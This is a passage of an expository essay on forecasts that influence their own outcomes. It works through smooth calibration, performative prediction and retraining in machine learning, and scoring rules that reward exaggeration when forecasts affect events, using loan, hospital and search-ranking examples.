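The procedure also helps with a weakness of the 1954 fixed-point theorem, which required the forecaster to know how people would react. Foster and Hart show that if an agent always reacts in the same continuous way, most of the forecasts must end up close to fixed points. A traffic service using the procedure every morning would eventually publish figures near 60 if drivers followed the forecast and near 50 if they opposed it, without needing to know which they did. The procedure doesn't help a pollster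 forecasting a single election, because it relies on repeated forecasts.

Kakade and Foster apply the same idea to repeated games. If all the players respond as well as they can to a public forecast of this kind, most of the forecasts are close to an equilibrium. If Holmes and Moriarty repeated their chase thousands of times, the published odds would usually be close to 60–40.

### What smooth calibration gives up

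The rainmaker keeps the day dry after a forecast of a 50.01 per cent chance of rain and makes it rain after a forecast of 49.99 per cent, although the two forecasts are almost identical. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting soaked is a loss of 2, so a person should carry one when the chance of rain is above 50 per cent. Someone who follows this rule carries the umbrella on every dry day and leaves it at home on every wet one. Their average loss is 1.5 a day, compared with 1 for someone who always carries an umbrella.

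Foster and Hart argue that the weaker test does decision-makers very little harm, because people who respond gradually to a forecast act much the same at 49.99 as at 50.01. They are right about such people. Someone who tosses a coin whenever the forecast is very close to 50 also loses only 1 a day on average. But the argument does not cover people or institutions that act on a sharp threshold.

Kakade and Foster suggest another remedy, in which listeners round the public forecast at random. A listener who hears 86.06 per cent would use 87 with probability 0.06 and 86 otherwise. The rounded forecasts are nearly calibrated in the ordinary sense, even if the agent sees the public forecast, as long as the rounding stays private. The listener supplies the randomness that Foster and Vohra's forecaster needed.

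The forecast can also be hard to compute. When the only outcomes are rain and no rain, the forecaster can find the point where φ is zero by repeatedly halving an interval. With many possible outcomes, the forecaster has to find a fixed point of the kind that Brouwer's theorem guarantees, and computer scientists believe no efficient method can do this in general. The randomized methods for ordinary calibration avoid this difficulty.

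### How quickly the error can fall

Earlier work showed that a forecaster can keep its total smooth calibration error over T rounds to the order of √T, but proved only that the worst-case total must reach the order of T^(1/3). *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) closes this gap by proving that some agent can force an expected total of at least (9/155)√T on any forecaster. The best achievable worst-case average error per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

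If the agent only tosses a fair coin each day, the forecaster can offset past errors with slightly biased forecasts and keep the total error far below √T, where T is the number of days. Ji and Gu's agent penalises this by tracking S, the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecast probabilities. The agent makes rain more likely when S is positive and less likely when it is negative. When T is 10,000 and S is 20, for example, the chance of rain is 65 per cent. To bring S back towards zero, the forecaster has to overstate the chance of rain when S is positive and understate it when S is negative, and this pattern of errors adds to the smooth calibration error. If S reaches √T/3 in either direction, the agent repeats the same weather until the end, so the forecaster can no longer reduce the error.

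This agent chooses the weather without seeing the current forecast. An agent who sees it can do at least as much damage, so the lower bound still holds. Ji and Gu also cite a deterministic forecaster from 2025 that keeps a closely related measure below 2√T + 1 on every sequence of outcomes, including those chosen by an agent who knows each forecast. Seeing the forecast therefore doesn't let the agent make the damage grow at a faster rate.

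### Perdomo's theorem

When a school forecasts each pupil's chance of graduating, the forecasts can affect who graduates. Counsellors often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance falls below a fixed threshold, so a pupil's actual chance may change abruptly when the forecast crosses that threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still learn to make calibrated predictions in such cases.

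Let x be what the school knows about a pupil, p the forecast and y the outcome. Perdomo checks the forecasts with a set of tests. Each test multiplies a pupil's forecast error, y − p, by a weight w(x, p) between −1 and 1, and the forecaster passes if the average of w(x, p) × (y − p) is close to zero. A test with the same weight for everyone checks only that forecasts and outcomes agree on average, which Perdomo treats as the requirement behind the 1954 papers. Other tests can check boys and girls separately, or high and low forecasts separately.

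The proof turns a game against an opponent into a method for ordinary data:

1. In each round, the forecaster commits to a rule that gives a forecast for every possible pupil.
2. Nature sees the rule, and so knows the forecast, before choosing the pupil and the outcome.
3. The forecaster uses the record to choose the next rule. Known algorithms, including one very similar to the procedure with φ above, keep the total weighted error on every test to the order of √n after n rounds, whatever Nature does.
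4. The school plays the part of Nature. The forecaster takes a pupil at random, publishes the forecast, waits for the outcome and repeats this n times. The guarantee holds against every opponent, so it also holds here.
5. The forecaster keeps all n rules. For each new pupil, the forecaster picks one of them at random and publishes its forecast.

If the total error in the game is at most B(n), and C is the number of tests, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of the final predictor on every test is at most

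B(n)/n + 4√((ln C + ln(1/δ))/n)

Since B(n) is of order √n, the whole bound is of order 1/√n. For ten tests and a probability of 95 per cent, Perdomo's formulas give an error of at most 1.2 percentage points after a million observations, and about 12 points after 10,000. No method can improve on the 1/√n rate in general, because even the error in estimating a coin's bias shrinks no faster than that.

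Perdomo does not need to assume that outcomes respond continuously to forecasts, only that they stay within fixed limits. But the tests in Perdomo's example algorithm must vary continuously with p, for the same reason that smooth calibration needs gradual weights.

The theorem also sets an easier target than the 1954 papers did. No single forecast can be correct for the complacent voters, who give candidate A 48 per cent if the forecast puts A above 50 and 52 per cent otherwise. If a pollster chooses between forecasts of 50 and 50.01 with equal probability, the forecasts will average 50.005 and the results 50, but each forecast will still be wrong by about two points.

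The theorem assumes that a pupil's outcome depends only on that pupil's characteristics and forecast, and that this dependence stays the same. It would not apply directly if pupils reacted to one another's forecasts, or if they changed their behaviour once they understood the system.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A forecast can be calibrated without being informative. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 100 per cent chance of rain for each wet day and 0 for each dry one, and the other gives 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella.

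Perdomo shows that this problem can be worse when forecasts affect outcomes. Suppose the probability of an event is p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right. But a forecaster who chooses with equal probability between 0.5 and a number slightly above it is right on average, and can pass every continuous test with as small an error as desired by moving the second number closer to 0.5. The event then happens about half the time. Because the forecasts are always about 0.5, they explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error is about 0.25.

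If the forecaster always published 0, the event would happen 1 per cent of the time and the average squared error would be 0.01. Always publishing 1 would give the same error. The calibrated forecaster's squared error is about 25 times as large, and no constant forecast would do worse. In the terms of performative prediction, such a forecaster is performatively stable but far from performatively optimal.

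Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should both match outcomes and steer them. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that calibration alone is a poor guide to which forecast to publish. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have equally small errors but lead to opposite results, and if the event is a pupil's graduation, the school should prefer one to the other.

### Reflective oracles

The rainmaker could also be a machine that queries an infallible predictor about itself and then does the opposite of what is predicted. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a predictor that can handle such a machine. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions which may be beyond any ordinary program. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may query the same oracle.

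The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

Suppose M asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q:

- If 1 − q is more than ½, the oracle must always answer yes. Then q = 1 and M never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
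- If 1 − q is less than ½, the oracle must always answer no. Then q = 0 and M always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is exactly ½, the oracle may answer at random, and q = ½ is consistent.

Any definite answer would make itself false here, so the oracle has to answer at random. It may also answer at random when either answer would be acceptable, as with a question about a fair coin where p is one half. When the probability differs from p, its answer is always definite. For example, if asked whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.4, it answers yes.

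Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all such questions at once, provided that the machines eventually stop and output 0 or 1. The oracle's random answers make the machine's behaviour random, so the solution ½ is a correct forecast of a probability here, although it was no use for predicting the contrary box's lamp. The oracle still does not predict which output M will produce on a particular run.

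Holmes and Moriarty can use the same oracle to reason about each other. Each in effect asks it which station is better for him, given what the other will do. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way play an equilibrium, and that the randomness in their mixed strategies comes from the oracle's answers. In the chase, those answers would have to follow the 60–40 odds.

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that a program can approximate one through a series of guesses that eventually get arbitrarily close to the right probabilities. They use this to construct agents with consistent beliefs about their own future behaviour. Nobody running the program can tell in general how close the current guess is, so a forecaster with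 a deadline could not know whether to trust it.

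## Performative prediction in machine learning

A bank that uses machine learning fits a model to past loans, then uses it to forecast whether each of thousands of applicants will repay. If those forecasts affect who repays, the next set of loans will differ from the set the bank used to fit the model. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data, but the retrained model then changes the data too.

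Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies models that change the data they forecast once deployed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues started the field with *Performative Prediction* (2020), in which they asked when repeated retraining settles on one model and how good that model is.

### The distribution map

A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, denoted θ. A data point z = (x, y) represents each person, where x is the person's features, such as income, and y is the outcome, such as whether the person repays. If the bank deploys the model with parameters θ, the features and outcomes of the people it deals with afterwards follow the distribution D(θ). The function D is called the distribution map. It is like the response function R, except that it takes a whole model and returns the distribution of a whole population.

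A loss function scores each forecast, for example by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The framework then rests on four definitions:

- The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces.
- A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ), with those data held fixed. Retraining then returns the same model.
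- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.
- The map D has sensitivity ε if changing the parameters by a distance d never changes the distribution by more than εd. The distance between two distributions is the "earth mover's distance". If each distribution were a heap of earth, this would be the least average distance that someone would have to move the earth to turn one heap into the other.

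A stable model is a fixed point of retraining, much as a correct public forecast is a fixed point of R. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a stable model can still be wrong about many people. It may be too simple to assign everyone the right probability, and stability means only that no model of the same type fits its data better.

### Two groups of borrowers

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin, which can be recast as a loan example. A bank sorts applicants into two groups, x = +1 and x = −1, and forecasts that a person in group x will repay with probability 0.5 + θx. The bank charges people with low forecasts more interest, which makes it harder for them to repay, so the true probability for a person in group x is 0.5 + (0.1 + 0.3θ)x.

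Suppose the bank starts with θ = 0 and forecasts 50 per cent for everyone. In the first group 60 per cent repay, and in the second 40 per cent. Retraining sets θ to 0.1, so the forecasts become 60 and 40 per cent. The first group now pays less interest and the second pays more, and the repayment rates move to 63 and 37 per cent. Each retraining replaces θ with 0.1 + 0.3θ, which gives 0, 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and so on. The sequence converges to the solution of θ = 0.1 + 0.3θ, which is about 0.143. The bank then forecasts 64.3 and 35.7 per cent, which match the rates at which the two groups repay.

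The optimal model differs from this stable model. With squared loss, the average loss in a group is p(1 − p) + (p − f)², where p is the true chance and f the forecast. The first term comes from chance and shrinks as p moves away from 50 per cent, while the second comes from forecast error. Substituting the formulas for p and f gives a performative risk of 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.25.

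| Model | Forecasts | Repayment rates | Loss from chance | Loss from wrong forecasts | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, θ = 0 | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| Stable model, θ ≈ 0.143 | 64.3%, 35.7% | 64.3%, 35.7% | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal model, θ = 0.25 | 75%, 25% | 67.5%, 32.5% | 0.2194 | 0.0056 | 0.2250 |

The optimal model's forecasts are off by 7.5 percentage points for both groups. It still has the lowest loss because its exaggerated forecasts push the repayment rates away from 50 per cent, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

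### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce performative risk. A forecaster can learn the patterns in the current data, or steer the population towards data that are easier to predict. Suppose the bank has deployed the stable model and considers switching to θ = 0.25. On the current data, the switch would raise the average loss by 0.0115, from 0.2296 to 0.2411, so a bank that cared only about learning would reject it. But the borrowers' reactions would then lower the loss by 0.0161, to 0.2250, which is below the stable model's loss.

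This gain leaves the second group worse off, since its repayment rate falls from 35.7 to 32.5 per cent. The conflict would be sharper if the two groups repaid equally often when the bank treated them alike, but reacted twice as strongly to forecasts, so that the true chance of repayment was 0.5 + 0.6θx. Retraining would then lead to θ = 0, where the bank correctly forecasts 50 per cent for everyone, but this stable model has the highest performative risk of any, at 0.25. To minimize the risk, the bank would forecast 100 per cent for one group and 0 for the other. Repayment rates would then be 80 and 20 per cent, and the risk would be 0.20 whichever group the bank favoured. In this framework, "optimal" means only that the forecasts have the lowest loss, whether or not the outcomes are good for anyone else.

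A forecaster can check whether a model is stable by collecting data after deploying it and seeing whether another model fits them better. Optimality is much harder to check, because those data do not show how people would react to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the forecaster observes nothing that contradicts the model, even if a better one exists.

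### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem is that retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point if the loss is strongly convex with constant γ and smooth with constant β, and the sensitivity ε is below γ/β. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance.

The slope of the loss grows by at least γ for each unit the parameters move away from their best values, and it changes by at most β when a data point moves by one unit. In the loan example both constants are 2, so ε has to be below 1. It is 0.3, so each retraining reduces the distance from the stable model to 30 per cent of what it was.

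To see why the theorem holds, let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data D(θ), and take two models θ and φ that are a distance d apart:

1. By the definition of sensitivity, D(θ) and D(φ) differ by at most εd.
2. On D(φ), the average loss is lowest at G(φ), so its slope there is zero. On D(θ), the slope at the same point can differ from zero by at most β × εd.
3. On D(θ), the average loss is lowest at G(θ), and its slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from there. Since the slope at G(φ) is at most βεd, G(φ) must lie within (εβ/γ)d of G(θ).
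4. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining therefore brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that exactly one model stays the same under retraining, and that repeated retraining approaches it.

Perdomo and colleagues show with small examples that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing:

- *No strong convexity.* Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the loss be yθ, and let y = εθ. If θ is positive, y is positive, and the loss is lowest at −1. After the switch to −1, y is negative and the loss is lowest at 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 for ever, however weak the reaction is. The stable model is θ = 0, but retraining never finds it unless it starts there.
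- *No smoothness.* If the loss has a sharp corner, a tiny change in the data can move the best model a long way. In their example with ε = 0.1, retraining jumps back and forth between 2 and −5.
- *Too much sensitivity.* With squared loss and y = 1 + εθ, retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. If ε is 1, θ grows by 1 every round and no stable model exists. If ε is 2, the stable model is −1, but a forecaster who starts at 0 gets 1, 3, 7 and 15.

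The pollster who repeatedly corrected a forecast had the same problem when voters reacted too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model still exists for any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameter set is closed, bounded and convex.

If the reaction changes abruptly as the prediction changes, there may be no stable model. In another of their examples, the outcome follows the rainmaker's rule, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0. An optimal forecast of ½ still exists, with a squared error of 0.25.

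### Looking for the optimal model

If the loss changes little when the data change, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the largest change in the loss when a data point moves by one unit. The bound is useful only if the reaction is weak. In the loan example, L is 2 and the bound is 0.6, which is more than the range of θ, from 0 to 0.5. The true distance is about 0.107.

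A forecaster who wants a better model than a stable one has to try out other models, but not all of them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses data from one deployment to evaluate undeployed models. The forecaster calculates an untried model's loss on the current data. The untried model's performative risk differs from this loss by at most Lε times its distance from the deployed model.

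Suppose the bank has deployed the stable model and considers θ = −0.5, which reverses the groups and forecasts 0 per cent for the first and 100 per cent for the second. Its loss on the current data is 0.643, and the margin is 0.6 × 0.643, or 0.386. Its performative risk is therefore at least 0.257, which is worse than the bank's current 0.2296, so the bank can reject this model without deploying it. For θ = 0.25, the same calculation gives a range from 0.177 to 0.305. This model is better than the current one, but the range includes 0.2296, so the bank would have to deploy the model to find that out.

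To do this calculation, the bank must know ε, or at least an upper bound on it. The method also treats deployments as experiments, which is easier to justify when ordering videos on a website than when setting interest rates.

### Applicants who change their features

In the loan example, the bank's interest rates change who repays. Applicants can also deliberately change their features to get a better result, which computer scientists call strategic classification. The framework covers both cases because D(θ) describes the data that follow deployment, whatever caused them to change.

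In the standard model of strategic classification, an applicant with features x chooses new features x′ to maximize the benefit of x′ minus the cost of changing from x to x′. Perdomo and colleagues use a simple version. Suppose the bank's risk score rises by θ for each unit of some feature. An applicant who lowers the feature by an amount a gains θa and incurs a cost of a²/(2ε). The best choice is a = εθ, because any further reduction adds more cost than benefit. If θ is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, for example, the applicant lowers the feature by 0.1. ε measures how easily applicants can change, and is also the sensitivity of the distribution map.

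They simulated this with records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. The simulated applicants could change three of their ten features, which were how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, and failed to converge when they were easy to change. A variant that takes one small step towards a better model in each round also converged when the features were hard to change, even though ε was never low enough for the corresponding theorem to guarantee it, so the conditions are stricter than necessary for some systems. Because the applicants' reactions were simulated, the results test the mathematics but not the assumption about how applicants behave.

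The simulated applicants lowered their scores without becoming any more likely to repay. A real borrower who pays off a debt may become safer, while one who only moves the debt to another lender does not. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a pupil's success. The number was informative only as long as families were not buying books to raise it.

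Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report several objections to the assumption that every applicant calculates perfectly. It implies that applicants who find it worthwhile to reach the threshold for a loan will move exactly to it, which produces sharp jumps that real populations often do not show. There can also be no stable model if some applicants do not react at all. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues avoids these problems because, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes, it assumes a smooth reaction and leaves people's aims out. However, the bank cannot use the framework to work out how large ε will be, whereas it could with a good account of applicants' costs and benefits.

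### Effects through other people's decisions

Like the teacher's belief in a student's ability, a model's forecast can change an outcome because someone else acts on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, gives two hospital examples. One model forecasts which patients will soon be readmitted, and staff give those at high risk extra care after discharge. If the care works, the patients stay well, which makes the forecast wrong. The other model forecasts which patients will die. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the forecast appears correct.

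Retraining can go wrong in both hospitals. Suppose a group of patients has a 40 per cent chance of returning without extra care and a 15 per cent chance with it, and the hospital gives the care to anyone with a forecast above 30 per cent. The first model forecasts 40 per cent, so the patients get the care and 15 per cent return. Because the care worked, the retrained model forecasts 15 per cent, so the next patients get no care and 40 per cent return. With the mortality model, the data never contradict the forecast, since nobody finds out how patients would have fared if doctors had continued to treat them. Merton's "reign of error" had the same cause.

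A forecast of what will happen under each decision avoids the first problem. The hospital could forecast 40 per cent without care and 15 per cent with it, and both figures would stay correct whatever the staff decided. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that the bank could forecast the risk of default at each interest rate. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through a decision that the institution records. It does not stop applicants from changing their features.

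To make such forecasts, the institution has to separate the effect of a decision from the features that led to it. In one approach that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, the institution records every forecast and uses it as an extra input when fitting a model of the outcome. Recording the forecasts may not be enough if they are a continuous function of the patient's features, because two patients with the same features then always get the same forecast, and the data cannot show what a different one would have done. If the institution adds some randomness to its forecasts, similar patients get different ones, and comparing these patients reveals the effect. Forecasts with only a few levels, such as "high" and "low", can also make the comparison possible.

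### Performative power

How much a forecaster can gain by steering people depends on how many people its forecasts reach and how strongly they react. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of this. It defines a firm's performative power as the most the firm could shift people's data, on average, by changing its algorithm. A firm with no performative power can learn from people's data but can't steer it, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to one that has to accept the market price.

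Competition reduces this power. In the 2022 paper's economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none. In the loan example, the decline is more gradual if borrowers deal with several banks and react to the average of their forecasts. A single bank minimizes its performative risk at θ = 0.25. If two banks each choose the best model given what the other does, both end up at about 0.18. Ten banks end up at about 0.149, close to the stable value of 0.143, because each has so little effect on borrowers that it gains almost nothing by exaggerating.

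Performative power is a maximum over many possible changes, so measuring the effect of any one change gives a lower bound on it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner took one such effect from an earlier study of search advertising, in which showing an advertisement in first position instead of second increased clicks per showing by 0.0048, or 21 per cent.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment on Google and Bing using a Chrome extension that rearranged search results before users saw them. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the first three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little for users to notice, and anyone who repeated a search got the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the websites.

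Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people took part. The researchers removed each person's first four days of data and any unreliable records, which left 45,625 clicks. The first result on Google received 43 per cent of clicks in its normal place and 24 per cent when it swapped places with the second, a relative fall of 44 per cent. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. The effect was larger still on the roughly 3 per cent of pages with a shopping box, where moving the first result down one place and showing advertisements and boxes above it reduced its clicks by 66 per cent compared with making neither change.

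The experiment also separates learning what users want from steering what they click. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that put the second-best result first would therefore collect data that seemed to confirm its choice, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the arrangements they tested are close to performatively stable. But Google's own first result received more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there. So Google's usual order partly reflects what users want, and position also has a large effect on clicks.

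The participants were people whom the researchers knew or had contacted by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. Only 1.1 per cent of the clicks came from Bing, too few for a precise estimate. Random assignment makes the effect on these participants' clicks convincing, but only for occasional changes. If a search engine put worse results first every day, users might learn to look further down the page or go elsewhere, and the effect could shrink.

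The researchers chose this experiment because of a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring Google's own shopping service in search results. To connect their results to such a case, they suppose that 80 per cent of a rival's visitors come from Google, and that 70 per cent of those come while the rival is among the first two results. If a change in the page can divert about 53 per cent of clicks from those two positions, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the rival's visitors. The 53 per cent figure comes from the experiment, but the 70 per cent is only an assumption.

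### What the forecaster still has to learn

To find an optimal model, a forecaster needs to know a good deal about the distribution map, but there is little evidence about real maps. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records one. Building such a dataset would require deploying many models on real people and recording the data that followed each. This would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and the dataset would cover only the models deployed. Researchers therefore usually take real records and add an invented reaction, as in the credit simulation. The search experiment measured real reactions, but only to a handful of arrangements.

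The original framework also assumes that people react to the model's exact parameters. Most applicants never see a bank's parameters, and react to the model's forecasts about them or to rough ideas about how it works. Later work therefore lets D depend only on the forecasts, so two models that give everyone the same forecasts produce the same data. Retraining can then converge under weaker conditions on the loss.

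Another simplification is that the population has no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same data. Traffic may settle within hours of a new forecast, but borrowers can take years to adjust. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension in which the new distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the model. In the loan example, suppose that repayment rates move only halfway towards their new level in each round. Retraining then gives 0, 0.1, 0.115, 0.125 and 0.131 instead of 0, 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139. It still approaches 0.143, but more slowly. A bank that measured the reaction after one round would see only half of it and underestimate how much its forecasts can influence borrowers.

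Several institutions may also retrain at once. Suppose two banks lend to the same people, whose true chance is now 0.5 + (0.1 + 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂)x. If either bank kept its model fixed, the other's retraining would converge, since 0.6 is below 1. If both start with the same model and retrain together, each change is 1.2 times the previous one, and the forecasts grow more extreme until they reach 0 and 100 per cent. Each bank could have tested its own model carefully and found no problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite proofs that retraining by several competitors converges if the combined reaction is weak enough.

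### From a sample to a population

Institutions often test a model on a small group before using it everywhere. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well the test results carry over when the test group, the wider population or both react to the model's forecasts. It proves upper limits on the error that hold with high probability. The proofs assume that reactions are continuous, but they don't require the forecaster to know what the reactions are.

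One part of the limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the test group grows. Another part comes from the reaction and rises with the share of the group whose data change. This second part can also grow with each retraining, exponentially if people react strongly and the fitted model depends heavily on the data. The worst case is when the test group makes the forecasts come true and the wider population makes them fail. For example, if drivers in San Francisco followed a navigation app's forecasts and drivers in the rest of the Bay Area acted against them, the app would look accurate in a San Francisco test, but that accuracy would not carry over to the rest of the Bay Area.

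Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German employment records. A job centre forecasts who will stay unemployed for a long time and sends people at high risk to training courses, which may help them find work sooner. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. The researchers calculate from this, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model's error on the whole population exceeds its error on the sample by at most 0.30. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of that, and the reaction of 3 per cent of the people for the other 0.29.

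This guarantee is weak. A forecast of 50 per cent for everyone has a logarithmic loss of 0.69, so a gap of 0.30 could remove much of a good model's advantage. The agency's records also did not include past forecasts, and people's features may have changed for reasons unrelated to a model, so Rodemann and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration. It still shows how a small reaction can matter far more than sampling error when the forecaster knows little about the form of that reaction.

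They also describe a trade-off between changing people's data and learning from them. A job centre that sends more people to courses may help more of them, but it can then guarantee less about how its model will perform elsewhere. By their formulas, the guarantee is strongest for the first model, fitted before anyone has reacted, and weakens with each retraining. The first model is not necessarily the most accurate, however. In the loan example, the first model the bank fits to data has θ = 0.1 and a performative risk of 0.234, and retraining reduces the risk to 0.2296. Retraining helps there because every borrower reacts by the same rule, which a forecaster who has tested a model on only one group cannot assume. Repeated tests are still useful because they give a better estimate of how many people will react when the model reaches everyone.

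## What a forecaster gains by publishing one forecast rather than another

The bank in the loan example could lower its average loss by exaggerating its forecasts, because borrowers' reactions made them easier to predict. Other forecasters who are paid more for accurate forecasts may have the same reason to exaggerate if their forecasts influence events.

### Payment for honest forecasts

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's payment based on the probability they report for an event and whether it happens. The rule is proper if a forecaster who cannot influence the event can never expect to earn more by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if they would always expect to earn less by doing so.

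Deducting the squared error from a fixed fee is a strictly proper rule. A forecaster who reports a probability p loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. If the true chance is q, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

As in the loan example, the first term comes from error in the forecast and the second from chance, which a forecaster without influence over the outcome can't change. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, an honest forecaster loses 0.21 on average, and one who reports 40 per cent loses 0.22.

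A forecaster with influence can reduce the second term by making the event more predictable. Suppose that publishing p makes the true chance R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only honest forecast is 60 per cent, but it does not have the lowest expected loss:

| Published forecast | True chance | Loss from wrong forecast | Loss from chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
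| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Substituting R(p) for q gives an expected loss of 0.30 − 0.1p, which falls as p rises, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating further, up to a forecast of 100 per cent.

A small exaggeration makes the forecast only slightly inaccurate. If reporting 61 instead of 60 per cent raises the true chance to 60.5 per cent, the half-point error adds only 0.000025 to the loss, while the change in the true chance reduces it by 0.001025. Under squared error, the temptation to exaggerate slightly can disappear only if the reaction is flat at the honest forecast, or if that forecast is 50 per cent, where a small change in the chance hardly affects how predictable the event is.

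Other rules have the same problem to a different degree. The logarithmic rule, which is also used in training large language models, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In the same example, the best report under this rule is about 82 per cent, and publishing it makes the true chance 71 per cent.

### No proper rule is safe from influence

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for some reactions, every strictly proper rule fails to give the honest forecast the best expected score, even when there is exactly one honest forecast. Their proof starts from an imaginary case in which the chance of the event always equals the published forecast, so R(p) = p. Under squared error, a forecast of 60 per cent then has an expected loss of 0.24 and a forecast of 100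 per cent has none. If the reaction changes slightly to R(p) = 0.9p + 0.06, the only honest forecast is 60 per cent, and its expected loss is still 0.24. A forecast of 100 per cent makes the chance 96 per cent and has an expected loss of 0.04. Another rule may favour a different forecast, but in the imaginary case every strictly proper rule gives some other forecast a better expected score than 60 per cent, and a small enough change to the reaction preserves that advantage.

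Such failures are also typical. For a smooth reaction drawn at random from a broad class, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

The more strongly people react to a forecast, the larger the error can be. Suppose a one-point change in the forecast never moves the true chance by more than L points. For a yes-or-no event, the best report then differs from the true chance by at most 50L points under squared error and about 22L points under the logarithmic rule. In the example L is 0.5, so the limits are 25 and 11 points, and the actual errors are 20 and 11. If L is below 1, the best report under squared error is also within 50L/(1 − L) points of the only fixed point. In the example that limit is 50 points, and the actual distance is 40.

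Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of events with five possible outcomes, scored by squared error. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions and found the best report for 948 of them; the calculation took too long for the other 52. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.100, and the median was 0.076. Moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.1. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. The errors were larger when people reacted more strongly, but they depended more on how unequal the probabilities were at the fixed point. These figures describe an expert who knows the reaction exactly and cares only about the score, so they do not measure how far real forecasters exaggerate.

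For yes-or-no events, someone who can choose the scoring rule can bring the best report as close to the truth as desired, provided L has a known limit. An exponential rule does this by penalizing errors much more at high probabilities than at low ones. But to keep the error within one point when L is 0.5, the rule has to penalize a small misstatement about 4,000 times as much near two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this impractical, because it would mean paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another. They prove that any rule that guarantees such a small error has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

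### Choosing among several honest forecasts

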